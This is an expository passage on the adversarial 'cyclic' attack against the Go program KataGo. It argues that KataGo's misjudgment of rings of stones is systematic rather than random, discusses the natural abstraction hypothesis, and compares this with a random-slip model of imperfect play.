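The most serious objection is that the adversary trained for about a million games to find positions that KataGo misjudges. Even if KataGo's errors were random, a program that looked for the largest ones would find many that favour it. If KataGo badly misjudged one position in a thousand at random, an adversary that examined 600 independent positions before a move would find at least one such error about 45% of the time. A long list of KataGo's losses is therefore not enough to show that the error is systematic.

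The adversary nearly always targets a ring of stones. If KataGo's errors were random, the adversary would exploit unrelated kinds of positions from one game to the next. Kellin Pelrine also turned the attack into a plan that he used in new positions without a computer, which he could not have done from random errors. Programs that other people trained independently make the same error, and they would not share it if it were random.

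The edited positions are even harder to explain by selection. Breaking the ring with one stone corrects the evaluation, even though most of the position stays the same. If the adversary had only found positions with unlucky errors, many other small edits should correct them just as well as edits that break the ring. Wang and colleagues also built one of their pairs by hand, so the adversary did not select it.

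Wu also observed that two months after ring positions entered KataGo's training, the network's move probabilities and win estimates had changed dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving from one network to the next. Random errors don't explain these changes. The examples were correcting a consistent mistake, though not everywhere, as the later ring attacks in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* showed.

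Wang and colleagues also compare the cyclic attack with other known weaknesses of Go programs. One opening, Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, requires unusual moves that programs often miss, but it works only if the players follow particular sequences. Copying the opponent's moves across the diagonal wins occasionally, when the program doesn't happen to play a good move that breaks the symmetry. The cyclic attack wins consistently against programs that search a great deal, and it doesn't need an exact sequence.

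### A concept close to liberties

If KataGo's error is systematic, the network may have learned a concept that nearly matches liberties. One commenter argued that this concept agrees with liberties almost everywhere in normal play, and that an adversary can magnify the small difference until it decides a game. In reply, Wu suggested that the network adds up liberties along the stones.

Ordinary games are a poor test for such a difference, because the two concepts would look identical in any game without a large, vulnerable ring. Even if such rings occurred in 0.1% of games, the upper limit of Wu's estimate, someone who watched 1,000 games would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

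The commenter saw KataGo's failure as evidence against the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will learn them. Liberties seem to be such a concept, because the rules of Go define them in a sentence. If a program that has played tens of millions of games learns something slightly different, the hypothesis looks weaker. Others disagreed. One thought the network had nearly learned the natural concept and lacked only robustness. Another pointed out that people can describe the attack in ordinary Go terms, such as living groups and races to capture, even though one could imagine an adversary winning with moves that made no sense to humans.

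KataGo is a single example, and it may have missed the concept because large rings were rare in its training. Its failure is evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which every learner converges on the exact concept, but it is only weak evidence about whether a learner with more varied experience would learn it. The resemblance to liberties is also still an inference from KataGo's mistakes.

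*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* reports a comparable error by a language-based Go agent in a simpler task. The researchers made 1,000 pairs of similar positions in which the same move puts a group in atari in the first position but not in the second. The agent called the move atari in 72.7% of the first positions and 59.6% of the second, and it got both right in only 14.6% of the pairs.

If the agent's mistakes in the two positions had been independent, it would have got both right about 29% of the time (0.727 × 0.404). It did so only half as often, which suggests that it relied on features that the two positions share. The researchers think it may recognise local signs of a group with few liberties without reliably determining whether exactly one is left. Like the edited rings, the pairs reveal an error that could easily be missed by testing positions separately. The agent is a very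 different kind of program from KataGo, so the comparison covers only the pattern of mistakes, not their cause.

### An ideal player with random slips

A common model of an imperfect player is an ideal player who sometimes makes mistakes. In the simplest version, the player has a small probability of error on each turn and otherwise chooses the best move. The model is convenient because it summarises the player's weakness in one number, which can be estimated from ordinary games.

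No single rate of random slips explains both KataGo's losses to the adversary and its strength against humans. Suppose that KataGo makes 100 moves in a game and that one serious slip loses. To lose 97.3% of its games to the adversary, it would have to slip on about 3.5% of its moves, or one in 28. But with 512 visits, its estimated rating is about 655 points above the best human's, so it should lose only about one game in 44 to that player. Even if slips caused all of those losses, KataGo would slip on only about one move in 4,400. The rate needed to explain its losses to the adversary is roughly 150 times higher, even though KataGo used more search in the games against the adversary.

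KataGo is more accurately described as a strong player that misjudges the ring. It leaves the ring alone and plays elsewhere, which would be reasonable if the ring were alive. This description also fits KataGo's high confidence and the change in its evaluation when someone breaks the ring. We can't use it to predict every case, because KataGo judges some rings correctly and the rule behind its mistakes is still unknown.

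The slip model fits another position better, one that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Black has several separate groups and can always win by connecting them and then capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays in one of the two gaps between a pair of black groups, Black only has to answer in the other. The plan is easy for a person, but Black has to carry it out over many moves without a mistake. When KataGo plays this position against itself, Black loses 40% of the time. If Black had to answer 20 times, an error rate of 2.5% per answer would produce that result.
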